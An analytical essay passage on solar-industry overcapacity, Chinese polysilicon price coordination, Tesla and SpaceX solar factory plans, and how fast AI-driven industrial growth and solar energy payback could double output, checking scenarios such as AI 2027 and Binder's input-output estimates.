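All of these limits on solar can be eased. Pakistani households and businesses put most of their panels on their own roofs, without waiting for large new grid connections. India now requires storage with new large solar projects. But batteries and power lines add costs that cheaper panels can't fully offset once panels are only a small part of the total cost.

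### Buying factories in order to close them

Polysilicon producers had the most surplus capacity. CRU estimates that Chinese plants can make about three times what the market needs. Every producer would gain from higher prices if others closed plants, but a company that closes its own bears the cost, and most of the gain goes to its competitors.

The largest producers therefore tried to share the cost of closing factories. In August 2025, Reuters reported, according to PV Tech, that a group led by Tongwei and GCL planned to buy and shut a third of China's polysilicon capacity. According to pv magazine, the six largest companies intended to raise about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). In December the industry set up a joint company with 3 billion yuan of capital. Tongwei's chairman, Liu Hanyuan, said it would regulate the flow of polysilicon and influence demand and price.

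A third of Chinese capacity is almost 1.1 million tonnes a year. Producers outside the six had only 700,000 tonnes, so the six would have had to idle some of their own plants as well. The budget was about $6.50 per kilogram of yearly capacity, roughly a tenth of the cost of building an American plant in 2014, as estimated from Powell and colleagues' figures. Even after this cut, Chinese producers would have had about twice the capacity they needed.

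The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition regulator, stopped the plan. On 6 January 2026 it called in the industry association and the main producers. It said they had been coordinating output, sales and prices since July 2025, and banned any agreement on prices, production, capacity or the division of profits. It gave them until 20 January to submit corrective plans. Polysilicon futures fell 9 percent on 8 January and another 8 percent the next day, to 51.3 yuan a kilogram.

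The coordination raised prices without reviving demand. By November 2025 the average polysilicon price had risen 39 percent since the start of the year, but module prices had risen only 2 percent. Johannes Bernreuter, the head of Bernreuter Research, complained that producers were raising prices while demand was low and stocks were growing. His firm had warned that excessive production cuts could lead to a shortage by 2028.

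Without the agreement, polysilicon soon sold for less than it cost to make. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) gives a late-July price of 30 to 32 yuan a kilogram. The article itself describes new rules that tighten limits on energy use, which is meant to push out inefficient plants, and set a common method of calculating costs to help regulators identify sales below cost. CRU says that standards due in early 2027 could force some module and polysilicon lines to upgrade or close, depending on how strictly officials enforce them.

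On 6 August, eight producers signed a pledge in Shanghai that their prices, including bids in tenders, would not fall below cost as calculated by the new method (Zhang 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). Such a pledge is easier to defend than a production quota, but using the same formula for costs can come close to setting a shared minimum price.

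The same eight companies met behind closed doors in Hangzhou on 11 October to discuss cutting output and ending sales below cost, pv magazine (2026) reports. Together they own more than 80 percent of China's effective polysilicon capacity. An October edition of pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) says producers had discussed a minimum price of 43 yuan a kilogram. This looks much like the coordination the regulator banned in January.

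Polysilicon output fell after the meeting. Chinese producers made 120,400 tonnes in September and about 105,000 in October, according to pv magazine's *Outcome pending on polysilicon action* (2026). They made 88,100 tonnes in November, and the industry's silicon branch expected about 85,000 in December, according to Yicai's *硅业分会：预计12月国内多晶硅产量将减至8.5万吨左右，环比降幅约3.5%* (2026). The November rate was about a third of capacity.

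Producers still had more than 560,000 tonnes in stock in late October. Demand was probably around 100,000 tonnes a month at the time, since October's output slightly exceeded demand. If output were 85,000 tonnes a month and demand stayed the same, the stock would take about three years to clear.

The price had recovered to 38.8 yuan a kilogram by late October, but buyers were reluctant to pay it, according to pv magazine's *China polysilicon prices hold amid market standoff, spot-futures gap* (2026). The article also gives this price as 0.081 yuan per watt, or just over 1 cent, which implies that a watt of panel now needs about 2.1 grams of polysilicon. Chinese modules sold for export at 10.7 cents per watt in October, according to pv magazine's *China solar module prices steady as proposed price floors meet skepticism* (2026), so polysilicon accounts for only about a ninth of their price.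 Raising the polysilicon price to the proposed floor of 43 yuan would add little more than a tenth of a cent per watt, which would hardly affect people buying panels, although the floor matters a great deal to polysilicon producers.

Modules sold for about 7.8 cents per watt at the end of 2024, although that figure comes from a different price series. CRU attributes higher manufacturing costs in early 2026 to more expensive silver, aluminium and plastic film, and to changes in China's export tax rebate.

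### Solar factories for AI

AI companies already influence the solar market by buying electricity. Large technology companies signed major contracts for solar power in North America in 2025, according to de l'Epine. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wants to make solar panels too.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk said that electricity was the limiting factor for AI. He held up China as a model, saying that it was putting more than 1,000 GW of solar into service each year, according to a paraphrase in *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026* (Umeh, 2026). That figure is far too high, since the whole world installed 698 GW in 2025. IEA PVPS estimates that China installed 415 GW that year, which is above the official count. Musk may have confused installations with manufacturing capacity, since Chinese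 factories could make about 1,150 GW of modules a year at the end of 2024.

Musk also said that SpaceX and Tesla were "both separately" working towards making 100 GW of solar a year in the United States, and that this would probably take about three years. His wording suggests 100 GW for each company, though Construction Dive treats it as a combined goal. Even a combined 100 GW would be more than twice what Americans installed in 2025.

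| Project | Yearly capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Buffalo, New York | just over 0.3 GW | operating |
| Tesla, Fort Bend County, Texas | undisclosed; one analyst infers more than 10 GW | earthmoving reported; Tesla has not confirmed construction |
| SpaceX, Bastrop, Texas | 10 GW | permit filings made; first cell line on order |
| Musk's goal for the United States | 100 GW, or 100 GW per company | mostly without identified factories |

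In July 2026, Tesla applied for a tax reduction on a $10.1 billion plant near Houston that would make ingots, wafers, cells and modules. Tesla said in the application that it was still evaluating sites and planned to start commercial operation in the first quarter of 2029. On that schedule, this first large plant would open at about the end of Musk's three years.

Tesla has not published the plant's capacity. In PV Tech's *Tesla plans US$10.1 billion vertically integrated solar cell plant in Texas*, the analyst Joe Hennessy compares it with a factory in Georgia that cost about $2.5 billion for 3.3 GW of annual capacity. At the same cost per watt, Tesla's $10.1 billion would buy about 13 GW, and 100 GW would cost about $76 billion. At the cost per watt of JinkoSolar's complex in China, $10.1 billion would buy about 70 GW.

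County commissioners approved incentives for the Tesla plant on 22 October, according to Pakistan Times' *Tesla Begins Work on $10.1 Billion Solar Manufacturing Project in Texas* (2026). In November a drone video showed machines levelling the site, and Musk reposted a message saying that construction had begun. Tesla Mag's *Project Crystal Sun* (2026) notes that neither he nor the company had announced this in their own words.

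SpaceX wants solar cells for satellites that would carry AI computers in orbit. Its permit filings describe a building with two floors, each making 5 GW of cells a year, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin* (2026). In November the German equipment maker Singulus announced a contract to supply the site. Texas Border Business' *SpaceX Signs Agreement with SINGULUS to Expand Solar Cell Production in Texas* reports that the contract covers one production line, due in the first half of 2027, and that the companies plan to add more later. Musk wrote that SpaceX had ordered equipment for 100 GW a year, but Mint's *SpaceX signs $69 million deal with Singulus* puts the value of the contract at $69 million, which is too little for that much capacity. It would come to 0.07 cents per watt, one two-hundredth of what JinkoSolar's complex cost per watt, and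 although cell lines are only part of such a complex, they cost more than that.

Satellite production would also have to grow very quickly. SpaceX aims to build satellites with 1 GW of computing power a year by late 2027, and Musk has said that 100 GW may be possible by 2030, according to *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (Uko, 2026). If he means 100 GW a year, doubling every year would be too slow, because going from 1 GW to 100 GW would take more than six and a half years. Each planned satellite would use up to 250 kilowatts for computing, according to Dir.bg's *Илон Мъск поръчва слънчеви панели за новия си проект "Разумното слънце"*, so 100 GW a year would require building and launching at least 400,000 satellites annually.

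Both companies are planning solar factories even though the world already has far too many. Trade barriers make American factories more attractive despite the surplus. From 4 December 2026 the United States imposes a 15 percent tariff and minimum prices on imported polysilicon products, in addition to earlier duties on panels from several countries.

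## What AI scenarios of 2025 and 2026 assume about industrial growth

Tesla expects to take more than two years to open its first large solar factory. In several AI scenarios, AI-directed robots build factories, and industry doubles about once a year. The scenarios differ in what they count as "industry". Their evidence for the one-year figure ranges from a comparison of weights to a calculation covering about 400 industries.

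### Robot factories in special economic zones

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company's AI overtakes people at every task during 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China are in an arms race by 2028 and set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules. Human workers build factories to the AI's instructions, and most of the new manufacturing capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month.

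Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the economy of the zones, rather than the world economy, would double in about a year if the zones had to make everything themselves, and in less than a year while they can buy goods from outside. The zones start with existing factories, which convert to robot production about five times as fast as factories converted to weapons production in the Second World War. By the time the robot economy is as large as the human one, it has made huge quantities of solar panels and mining machines for later growth.

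Solar manufacturers have also built ahead of demand, most recently from 2022 to 2024, but they had to guess how many panels buyers would want, and they lost money when they guessed wrong. In the scenario, a single planner decides both how many panels the factories make and how many the zones use.

Kokotajlo and colleagues base the one-year figure partly on a comparison with car factories, given in a note. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, Tesla's 4.5-million-square-foot factory in Shanghai would weigh about 590,000 tons. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. It therefore produces its own weight in cars in about five months, and a robot economy might likewise reproduce itself in less than a year.

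But the Shanghai plant makes cars rather than factories, and it relies on steel and parts from elsewhere. To reproduce itself, an economy also has to copy the steel mills, mines and power stations that the car factory depends on. The world's solar module capacity grew by only 54 percent in 2023, although a similar measure implies that solar factories could double every year. At 2023 prices, JinkoSolar's complex in Shanxi could make modules worth its own cost in a little over eight months of full output, but most of that revenue had to pay for materials, power and wages.

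*AI 2027* also cites plants and insects that can double in weeks, bacteria that can double in hours, and a hypothetical artificial alga that covers the oceans in two months. These examples are good evidence that physics allows very fast copying, but they don't show how soon an industry could do it. In the story itself, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 32. If today's economy doubles every 20 years, that means doubling every seven or eight months.

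A million robots a month would be about 700 times current production. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that a shortage of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times current output, which implies that current output is about 17,000 a year. Reaching 12 million a year would take nine and a half doublings, or 8 to 13 years at the 10 to 16 months per doubling that Epoch AI derives for mature types of robot. The zones in the story reach that rate within months, so the figure of a million a month depends almost entirely on how fast AI could convert existing factories.

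### Two estimates of how fast robots could double

The research organisation Forethought published *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it describes as a rough note, a month after *AI 2027* appeared. It uses "industrial explosion" to mean accelerating physical growth once AI-directed robots and factories can build more of themselves. The doublings it describes are in the number of robots and other machines that do physical work. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

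Forethought expects AI to raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots take over the physical work. Better-instructed workers might produce twice as much, better-run firms might produce three times as much, and a shift of office workers into manual jobs might double the workforce. This gain would happen only once, so continued doubling would require machines that make more machines.

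The first estimate of the doubling time divides the value of factories and equipment by the value they add in a year. American manufacturers owned $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so they would take

5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

to produce the equivalent of their own capital. (The note prints billions for trillions and gives the formula upside down, but the result is right.) Forethought then assumes that superhuman management would shorten this by a factor of two to four, which brings it down to a year or less. Without that assumption, the estimate stays at about two years.

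The division leaves out compounding. If new machines could start making further machines at once, the doubling time would be 0.693 × 2.1 = 1.4 years. It also leaves out wear. If a tenth of the equipment wore out each year, the doubling time would rise back to 1.8 years. These two omissions nearly cancel, but the division also leaves out the power stations, mines and railways that manufacturers need to keep expanding for long. Power stations in particular need a lot of capital relative to their output.

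Forethought also estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running day and night works three times as many hours and, under expert direction, might do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. If an owner normally spreads that cost over ten years but the robots have to double in one, the factory cost included in each robot's price rises tenfold. Factories also take one or two years to build. The note then shortens the estimate to about a year or less, assuming that half the cost of a robot is human mental work that AI could do almost for free.

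A worker's wage is a poor measure of how fast robots can copy themselves. The $240,000 reflects the scarcity of human workers, and the price of the work would fall as robots multiplied, just as the price of polysilicon fell once enough new plants opened. A short payback time gives investors a reason to build, but it doesn't measure how many machines, motors and chips existing factories can make. Forethought puts less weight on this estimate than on the first.

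The note also gives inconsistent estimates of the initial doubling time, "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" in the appendix with the calculations. In support, Forethought points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. For solar this is correct as a long-run average, though at the 2025 growth rate installed capacity would take 2.6 years to double. But solar manufacturers could buy glass, power and machinery from an economy far larger than their own industry, whereas a robot economy that has outgrown its suppliers has to expand all of them as well.

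### Learning curves that speed up growth

Forethought expects the doubling time to shrink as robots become easier to make. If a robot takes half as much effort to make, the same machines can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Forethought concludes from published learning curves that the number of robots would double between one and five times for each doubling of the growth rate. For the economy as a whole, the figure is three doublings, which corresponds to a learning rate of 21 percent, almost the same as the 20 percent often quoted for solar modules.

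This rule has drastic consequences. Let N be the number of robots, N₀ the number at the start and r₀ the initial growth rate. If three doublings of N double the growth rate, then

dN/dt = r₀ N (N/N₀)^(1/3),

and N becomes infinite after 3/r₀ years. Starting from a doubling time of one year (r₀ = 0.693), that happens after 4.3 years. Some other limit would obviously take over before then. Forethought suggests that doubling times might bottom out at days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

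Solar panels followed a learning curve for 25 years, but their growth did not accelerate. Installed capacity doubled 12.4 times between 2000 and 2025. At a learning rate of 20 percent, cost halves every 3.1 doublings. By Forethought's rule, the growth rate doubles each time cost halves, so it should have doubled four times. Instead, it fell from more than 50 percent a year in the first decade to 31 percent in 2025.

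The rule works only if builders spend everything they save on building more. Solar manufacturers passed most of their savings on to customers, who bought more panels, but not enough to keep the percentage growth constant. A planner who owned the whole robot economy could reinvest all the savings, so the solar record doesn't refute the rule, but it does mean that falling costs alone won't produce the acceleration.

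### A plan with a limit on growth

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The group calls the scenario, subtitled "Plan A", a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, America makes only good choices in the story so that readers can measure other policies against it. Rodriguez and Cox report in a podcast summary that the group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance.

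Even in this restrained version, Rodriguez and Cox describe GDP growth of about 85 percent by 2032 or 2033. If that is a yearly rate, the economy doubles in 1.1 years. In the scenario, countries agree to grow no faster than one doubling a year and enforce this with tradable permits for computing power.

In a footnote to the scenario, quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. (The footnote's wording is "200x orders of magnitude", evidently a slip, since average wealth rises about 200 times in the same note.) Growing 200-fold in ten years means growing 70 percent a year, or doubling every 1.3 years.

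GDP measures the value of what people buy, so it could grow 200-fold with a much smaller increase in energy use, for example if much of the growth came from services that AI provides. The 200-fold figure comes from the project's economic model, in which governments also restrict the production of robots. Because it is part of a recommended plan, it is weaker evidence than a forecast would be. It still shows how differently people in the two fields think about speed. The solar fleet's fastest growth in any year since 2000 was 82 percent, in 2008, from a tiny base, while in Plan A governments have to limit the whole world economy's growth to 100 percent a year.

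### How an input-output table gives a growth rate

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate. He published the calculations in a series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), and a plain summary in August, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). His work is not fully independent of the earlier estimates. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its comparison of capital and output, and *AI 2027* refers readers to Forethought's analysis and mostly agrees with it. All three estimate a doubling time of about a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

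An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. If robots replace all workers, growth depends on how fast this equipment can produce more of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum rate.

An example with invented numbers shows the method for an economy with two industries, machines and electricity. To make $1 of machines a year, the machine industry needs $1 of machines in its factories and uses 20 cents of electricity. To make $1 of electricity a year, power companies need $3 of machines in their power stations. The example assumes that nothing wears out and that people consume nothing.

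Let m be the yearly output of machines and e the yearly output of electricity. Only the machine industry uses electricity, so e = 0.2m. Every new machine goes into expanding one of the two industries. If both grow at the rate g, together they need g(m + 3e) of new machines a year, which gives

m = g (m + 3e) = g (m + 0.6m) = 1.6 g m.

Dividing by m gives g = 1/1.6 = 0.625 a year. Growth compounds continuously here, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g = 0.693 / 0.625 = 1.1 years. If power stations needed $6 of machines instead of $3, g would fall to 0.45 and the doubling time would rise to 1.5 years, so energy that takes a lot of equipment to produce slows the growth of the whole economy.

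Binder does the same for 398 American industries, with data for 2017. If x lists the output of every industry, the equation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where A holds the inputs that each industry uses up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B the equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. He solves it for the highest growth rate that every industry can sustain together. The table gives his results as doubling times in years, adding one complication in each row.

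| Assumption | Factories run as they do now | Emergency operation, day and night | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New equipment and buildings take time to become useful | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume about half the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

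Binder expects an automated economy to run somewhere between the last two columns of the table. The headline doubling time of one year then holds if the economy reinvests everything, but if people consume half the output, doubling takes 1.2 to 2.2 years. In the August summary, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. The comparable figure in the table, which includes delays and costlier mining, is 26 months for emergency operation.

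Data for other rich countries give similar results. If labour were free and factories ran as they do now, doubling times would range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 years in Germany. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures Binder considers unreliable.

In Binder's table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time under emergency operation from 0.9 to 1.5 years. The cost of robots therefore matters more than he suggests in his summary, where he writes that even such an increase would not slow growth significantly.

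The choice of energy supply also affects the doubling time. Binder calculates that oil would run short after about one doubling of the world's buildings and equipment. If solar panels and four-hour batteries replaced every power station at projected 2030 costs, the economy would double in 1.5 years under emergency operation, compared with 0.9 years on fossil fuels. With 2023 technology it would take 1.9 years. A later part of the series, on how long energy systems take to generate as much energy as was used to build them, also gives a doubling time of about a year and a half for a solar-powered economy.

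These solar figures don't yet include construction delays or consumption. The table's third row is meant to account for replacing fossil fuels, but under emergency operation it adds only a tenth of a year to the doubling time. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar panels and batteries would have a doubling time of 1.5 years at that point, and construction delays would lengthen that further.

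### The slow first doubling of energy

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with about 1 percent in the United States today, and construction makes up almost 20 percent, compared with 5 percent. A consumer economy has to build up these industries before it can grow at the maximum rate.

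The two-industry example also shows the delay. Suppose that power stations produce $100 of electricity a year, of which households use $98 and the machine industry uses $2 to make $10 of machines. Households keep using $98 of electricity a year, and every new machine goes into growth. Machine output grows by the full 0.625 a year from the start, but total electricity output hardly changes at first because the machine industry uses so little of it.

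For electricity output to double to $200, the machine industry has to become 51 times as large, which takes ln 51 / 0.625 = 6.3 years. The second doubling of electricity output takes another 1.7 years and the third takes 1.3, by which point growth is close to its maximum rate.

Binder has modelled this transition for the United States with 71 industries. In the version where households keep today's level of consumption and everything else goes into growth, the output of utilities, mainly electricity, takes 4.3 years to double with factories running as they do now, and another 1.9 years to double again. With emergency operation, the two doublings take 2.4 and 1.4 years. Energy production therefore cannot double within the first two years in any of his main cases, even before he allows for construction time. A realistic delay of up to half a year raises the 2.4 years to about four, and in his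 summary he gives four years for the first doubling and two for the second.

In the same model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start small compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity takes longer to double because it is already a large industry, so there is less spare output to redirect into it, and because power stations need a lot of equipment. Scrapping shops and offices to reuse their materials saves a few months at most.

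Doubling the world's electricity supply in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year. Solar capacity has been growing faster than that, but solar still provides a small part of the supply. The panels installed in 2025 can meet about 2.6 percent of the world's electricity demand, so doubling the supply with solar alone would take about 27 TW of new panels. Installing them over four years would require nearly ten times the 2025 rate of installation.

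The slow start doesn't contradict *AI 2027*, because its special zones begin as a small part of the economy. They can double several times by buying machines and power from the rest of the economy, as solar manufacturers did. The four-year delay applies when a whole country's energy supply has to double.

### Construction time

New factories produce nothing until they are finished, and in a fast-growing economy this waiting is expensive. Let a be the growth rate the economy would reach if every new machine went to work at once, and τ the delay in years. The equipment that starts work today left the factory τ years ago, when output was smaller by the factor e^(−gτ). The actual growth rate is therefore the solution of

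g = a e^(−gτ).

An economy that would double in one year without delays takes 1.3 years with a six-month delay, 1.6 years with a one-year delay, and 2.0 years with a two-year delay. Delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. If the economy could double in six months without delays, it would still take 1.4 years with a two-year delay. In the third part of his series, Binder uses a model of this kind to explain why construction time becomes the main limit once it approaches the doubling time.

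The delay in the formula is shorter than the construction time, because builders add materials gradually and the last machines arrive just before the plant opens. Binder uses about half the construction time. Polysilicon plants in the 2000s took 18 months to three years to build, which gives a delay of nine to 18 months. If every industry had delays that long, a one-year doubling time would become 1.4 to 1.8 years.

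In his table, Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, or about a year of construction. That is already normal in China, where Epoch AI estimates that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months and the fastest take 6 to 9. In most Western countries, it estimates two years or more. The record Binder cites is 168 days, for Tesla's Shanghai factory.

Permits and grid connections are harder to speed up. Binder assumes in his faster calculations that AI eliminates all regulatory delays. Robots could build an American power project faster, but a government would have to shorten the years-long wait for a grid connection or waive the rules, as in the special zones of *AI 2027*.

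These faster calculations give a doubling time of four to eight months without any new inventions. Binder gets this figure by assuming that industry does without offices and other things that only human workers need, builds cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and goes back to older production methods. An American steel mill of 1947 needed many more workers than one of 2017 but less machinery per ton, which is an advantage when robots make labour cheap. He is more confident about removing the offices than about the other changes.

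### Who would want so much industry

Binder's maximum growth rate assumes that every machine is used to make more machines, so none are sold to customers. Solar manufacturers, however, had to sell their panels, and in 2024 customers and grids limited growth while factories stood idle.

Binder answers that competition would force companies and countries to reinvest. If two countries start equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has twice the industry of the second after two years. He also doubts that regulation could stop the build-out for long, because the profits would go to whichever country allowed it. The input-output tables can't test this argument, because it is about politics.

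Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* disagreed about this point in the comments. One suggested that owners of AI might expand without limit to win an arms race or to remake the world to fit their ideology or religion. Another replied that these scenarios were very specific and not what people usually mean when they predict explosive growth. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

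Binder also considers what happens if robots can't do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because people could move from the other 19. This is a reasonable answer if labour is the scarce resource. In the solar industry, the scarce resource was usually a material such as polysilicon, and more workers would not have produced it sooner without new plants or better processes.

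Reinvestment affects the first doubling of energy production less than it affects the long-run growth rate. In Binder's transition model, reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output doesn't make the first doubling any faster, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster. US energy production in the model still doubles within seven years if the country reinvests only 30 percent of output and new equipment takes a year to become useful.

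## How fast solar power could supply the energy to build more solar power

Making solar panels takes energy, which limits how fast solar power can grow on its own output. A solar plant's energy payback time is how long it must run to generate as much energy as it took to build. This is about a year for today's panels, so a fleet that doubled every year on its own output would have little energy left for other uses.

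### The payback limit

Let K be the capacity of all the panels in service, E the energy needed to build one unit of capacity, and T the payback time in years. By definition, one unit of capacity generates E/T of energy a year, so the whole fleet generates KE/T. If all of this goes into building more panels, then

E dK/dt = KE/T, which simplifies to dK/dt = K/T.

If the energy payback time is T years, the fleet grows continuously at a rate of 1/T a year and doubles every 0.693T years. With a payback time of one year, it doubles in 0.69 years, a little over eight months, because panels built early in the year help power the factories for the rest of it.

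Doubling in one year requires a continuous growth rate of 0.693 a year. The energy payback time therefore can't be longer than 1/0.693 = 1.44 years, and at that limit, building new panels would use all the energy the existing ones produce, leaving none for homes, computers or anything else.

If only a share s of the output goes into new panels, the growth rate falls to s/T. If the payback time T is one year, and half of the output goes into new panels and half to ordinary users, the growth rate is 0.5 a year and the fleet doubles every 1.4 years. To double every year with the same split, the fleet would need a payback time of 0.72 years, or just under nine months.

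The delay formula from the previous section applies here too. If factories use the energy an average of τ years before the panels start work, the longest payback time that still allows a yearly doubling is

T = 1.44 s / 2^τ.

If all of the output is reinvested, an average delay of six months lowers the limit from 1.44 years to 1.02, and a delay of one year lowers it to 0.72. If only half is reinvested and the delay is six months, the limit is 0.51 years.

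If panels last 25 years, wear hardly matters in a fleet that doubles every year, because 25-year-old panels are a negligible part of it.

### Energy cannibalism

Solar researchers have known about this limit for decades. In *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance*, a review of 40 years of solar manufacturing, Atse Louwen and colleagues credit Grimmer and colleagues as among the first to raise it. Grimmer's group argued that solar technologies should quickly generate as much energy as was used to make them, and should last a long time. A later study assumed that the energy needed to make a panel would stay constant, and concluded that monocrystalline solar should grow by no more than about 7 percent a year.

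The engineer Joshua Pearce applied the same reasoning to greenhouse gases in a series of papers from 2008 to 2010. No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012) uses its title term to mean the growth of an energy industry so rapid that it uses up the output of the industry's existing plants. A growing energy industry reduces emissions only while its growth rate is below one divided by its payback time. Pearce applied this rule to nuclear power as well as to renewable energy.

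*Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth* (Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi, 2010) distinguishes between the critical growth rate, at which a growing group of power plants supplies no new energy for other uses, and a lower, optimum rate, at which it supplies the most. In the simple model above, the critical rate is 1/T, and the constant growth rate that gives the largest surplus H years from now is 1/T − 1/H. With a payback time of one year and a ten-year horizon, that means reinvesting 90 percent of output, which leaves 10 percent for other uses in the meantime.

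The solar industry of the 2000s exceeded the critical rate. Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University compared the electricity that the world's panels generated with the electricity needed to make and install new ones. In *Energy Balance of the Global Photovoltaic (PV) Industry* (2013), they found that the industry was a net consumer of electricity as recently as 2010. They estimated a more than 50 percent chance that it had become a net producer in 2012, and expected that before 2020 it would repay the electricity used in its early growth.

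*Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden 2013), Stanford's announcement of the study, adds that five years earlier the industry had used 75 percent more energy than it generated. That figure allows a rough check on the payback time, T. A fleet growing at a continuous rate g uses about gT times its own output to build new panels. Installed capacity grew by 82 percent in 2008, a continuous rate of 0.6 per year, so a ratio of 1.75 implies a payback time of about 2.9 years.

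Benson attributed the turnaround largely to a steady fall in the energy needed per panel. Slower growth probably contributed at least as much. Installed capacity grew by about 41 percent in 2012, a continuous rate of 0.34 per year. At that rate, the industry would have broken even on energy even if the payback time had stayed at 2.9 years.

The same announcement projected that if solar kept growing at the same rate, it would supply about 10 percent of the world's electricity in 2020. Building new panels would use 9 percent of the world's electricity at the 2012 payback time, or less than 2 percent if energy use per panel kept falling. Solar grew more slowly, so it supplied only about 3 percent in 2020.

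Critics used the early energy deficit as an argument against solar power. Low-tech Magazine's *How sustainable is PV solar power* (2015) argued that the industry had still used more energy than its panels had generated, mainly because companies made and installed panels in the wrong places. Louwen and colleagues estimated a year later that the panels' total output had probably overtaken the industry's energy use before 2012. Their 95 percent range for the break-even year was 1997 to 2015 assuming realistic panel performance, and 2009 to 2018 assuming poor performance.

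In *Solar panels now pay back the energy used to make them* (2016), Carbon Commentary asked the researchers whether slower growth, such as 20 percent a year, would have repaid the energy debt sooner. They said it probably would have, but that the payback time would also have fallen more slowly, because manufacturers learn to use less energy as they produce more. The old growth limit of 7 percent a year left out this effect. The industry grew several times faster than that and still became a net producer of energy.

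### Payback time and sunshine

Energy payback times fell from around five years in 1992 to about one year by the mid-2010s, according to Louwen and colleagues. These figures cover the inverter and support structure as well as the panel. They assume 1,700 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre a year, which is high by European standards, and losses of 25 percent from causes such as heat, dirt and wiring.

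The energy needed to make a monocrystalline system, now the usual kind, fell by 12 percent with each doubling of installed capacity. That is slower than the 20 percent fall in module prices, because companies try to cut their total costs, and energy is only one of them. In Golden's example from the early 2010s, wiring, inverters, installation and permits made up a third of the cost of a system but only 13 percent of the energy used.

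Extending the fitted curve for energy use to the 2,974 GW in service at the end of 2025 gives an energy payback time of about 0.9 years under standard conditions. The world's panels get less sun than that on average, which raises the payback time to about one year. Installed capacity grew by 31 percent in 2025, a continuous rate of 0.27 per year, so building new panels used roughly a quarter of the energy the existing ones generated.

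More sunshine shortens the payback time in direct proportion. The table starts from one year at 1,700 kilowatt-hours and assumes the same losses everywhere.

| Sunlight on the panel (kWh per m² a year) | Payback time (years) | Doubling time if all output is reinvested (years) | Doubling time if half is reinvested (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (cloudy northern Europe) | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1,700 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
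| 2,300 (desert) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If there were no delays, solar panels in a desert could supply enough energy to double their number every year and still leave half of their output for other uses. Panels in cloudy northern Europe could not double every year even if all their output went into making more panels. Germany had about 40 percent of the world's panels in the early 2010s, and Dale pointed out at the time that its sunshine "isn't that great".

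Published payback times also vary because many describe old factories. A review of studies from 2005 to 2013 found averages of 3.1 years for polycrystalline panels and 4.1 years for monocrystalline ones. Louwen and colleagues reject a much less favourable estimate by Ferroni and Hopkirk because it overstated the energy needed to make panels and understated their output and lifespan.

The energy payback time also depends on which energy uses are counted. *Energy and Carbon Payback Times for Modern U.S. Utility Photovoltaic Systems* (2024), from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), notes that operating and dismantling a plant also take energy. In a fleet that doubles every year, the energy for dismantling is needed so late that it barely affects growth.

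### Electricity and primary energy

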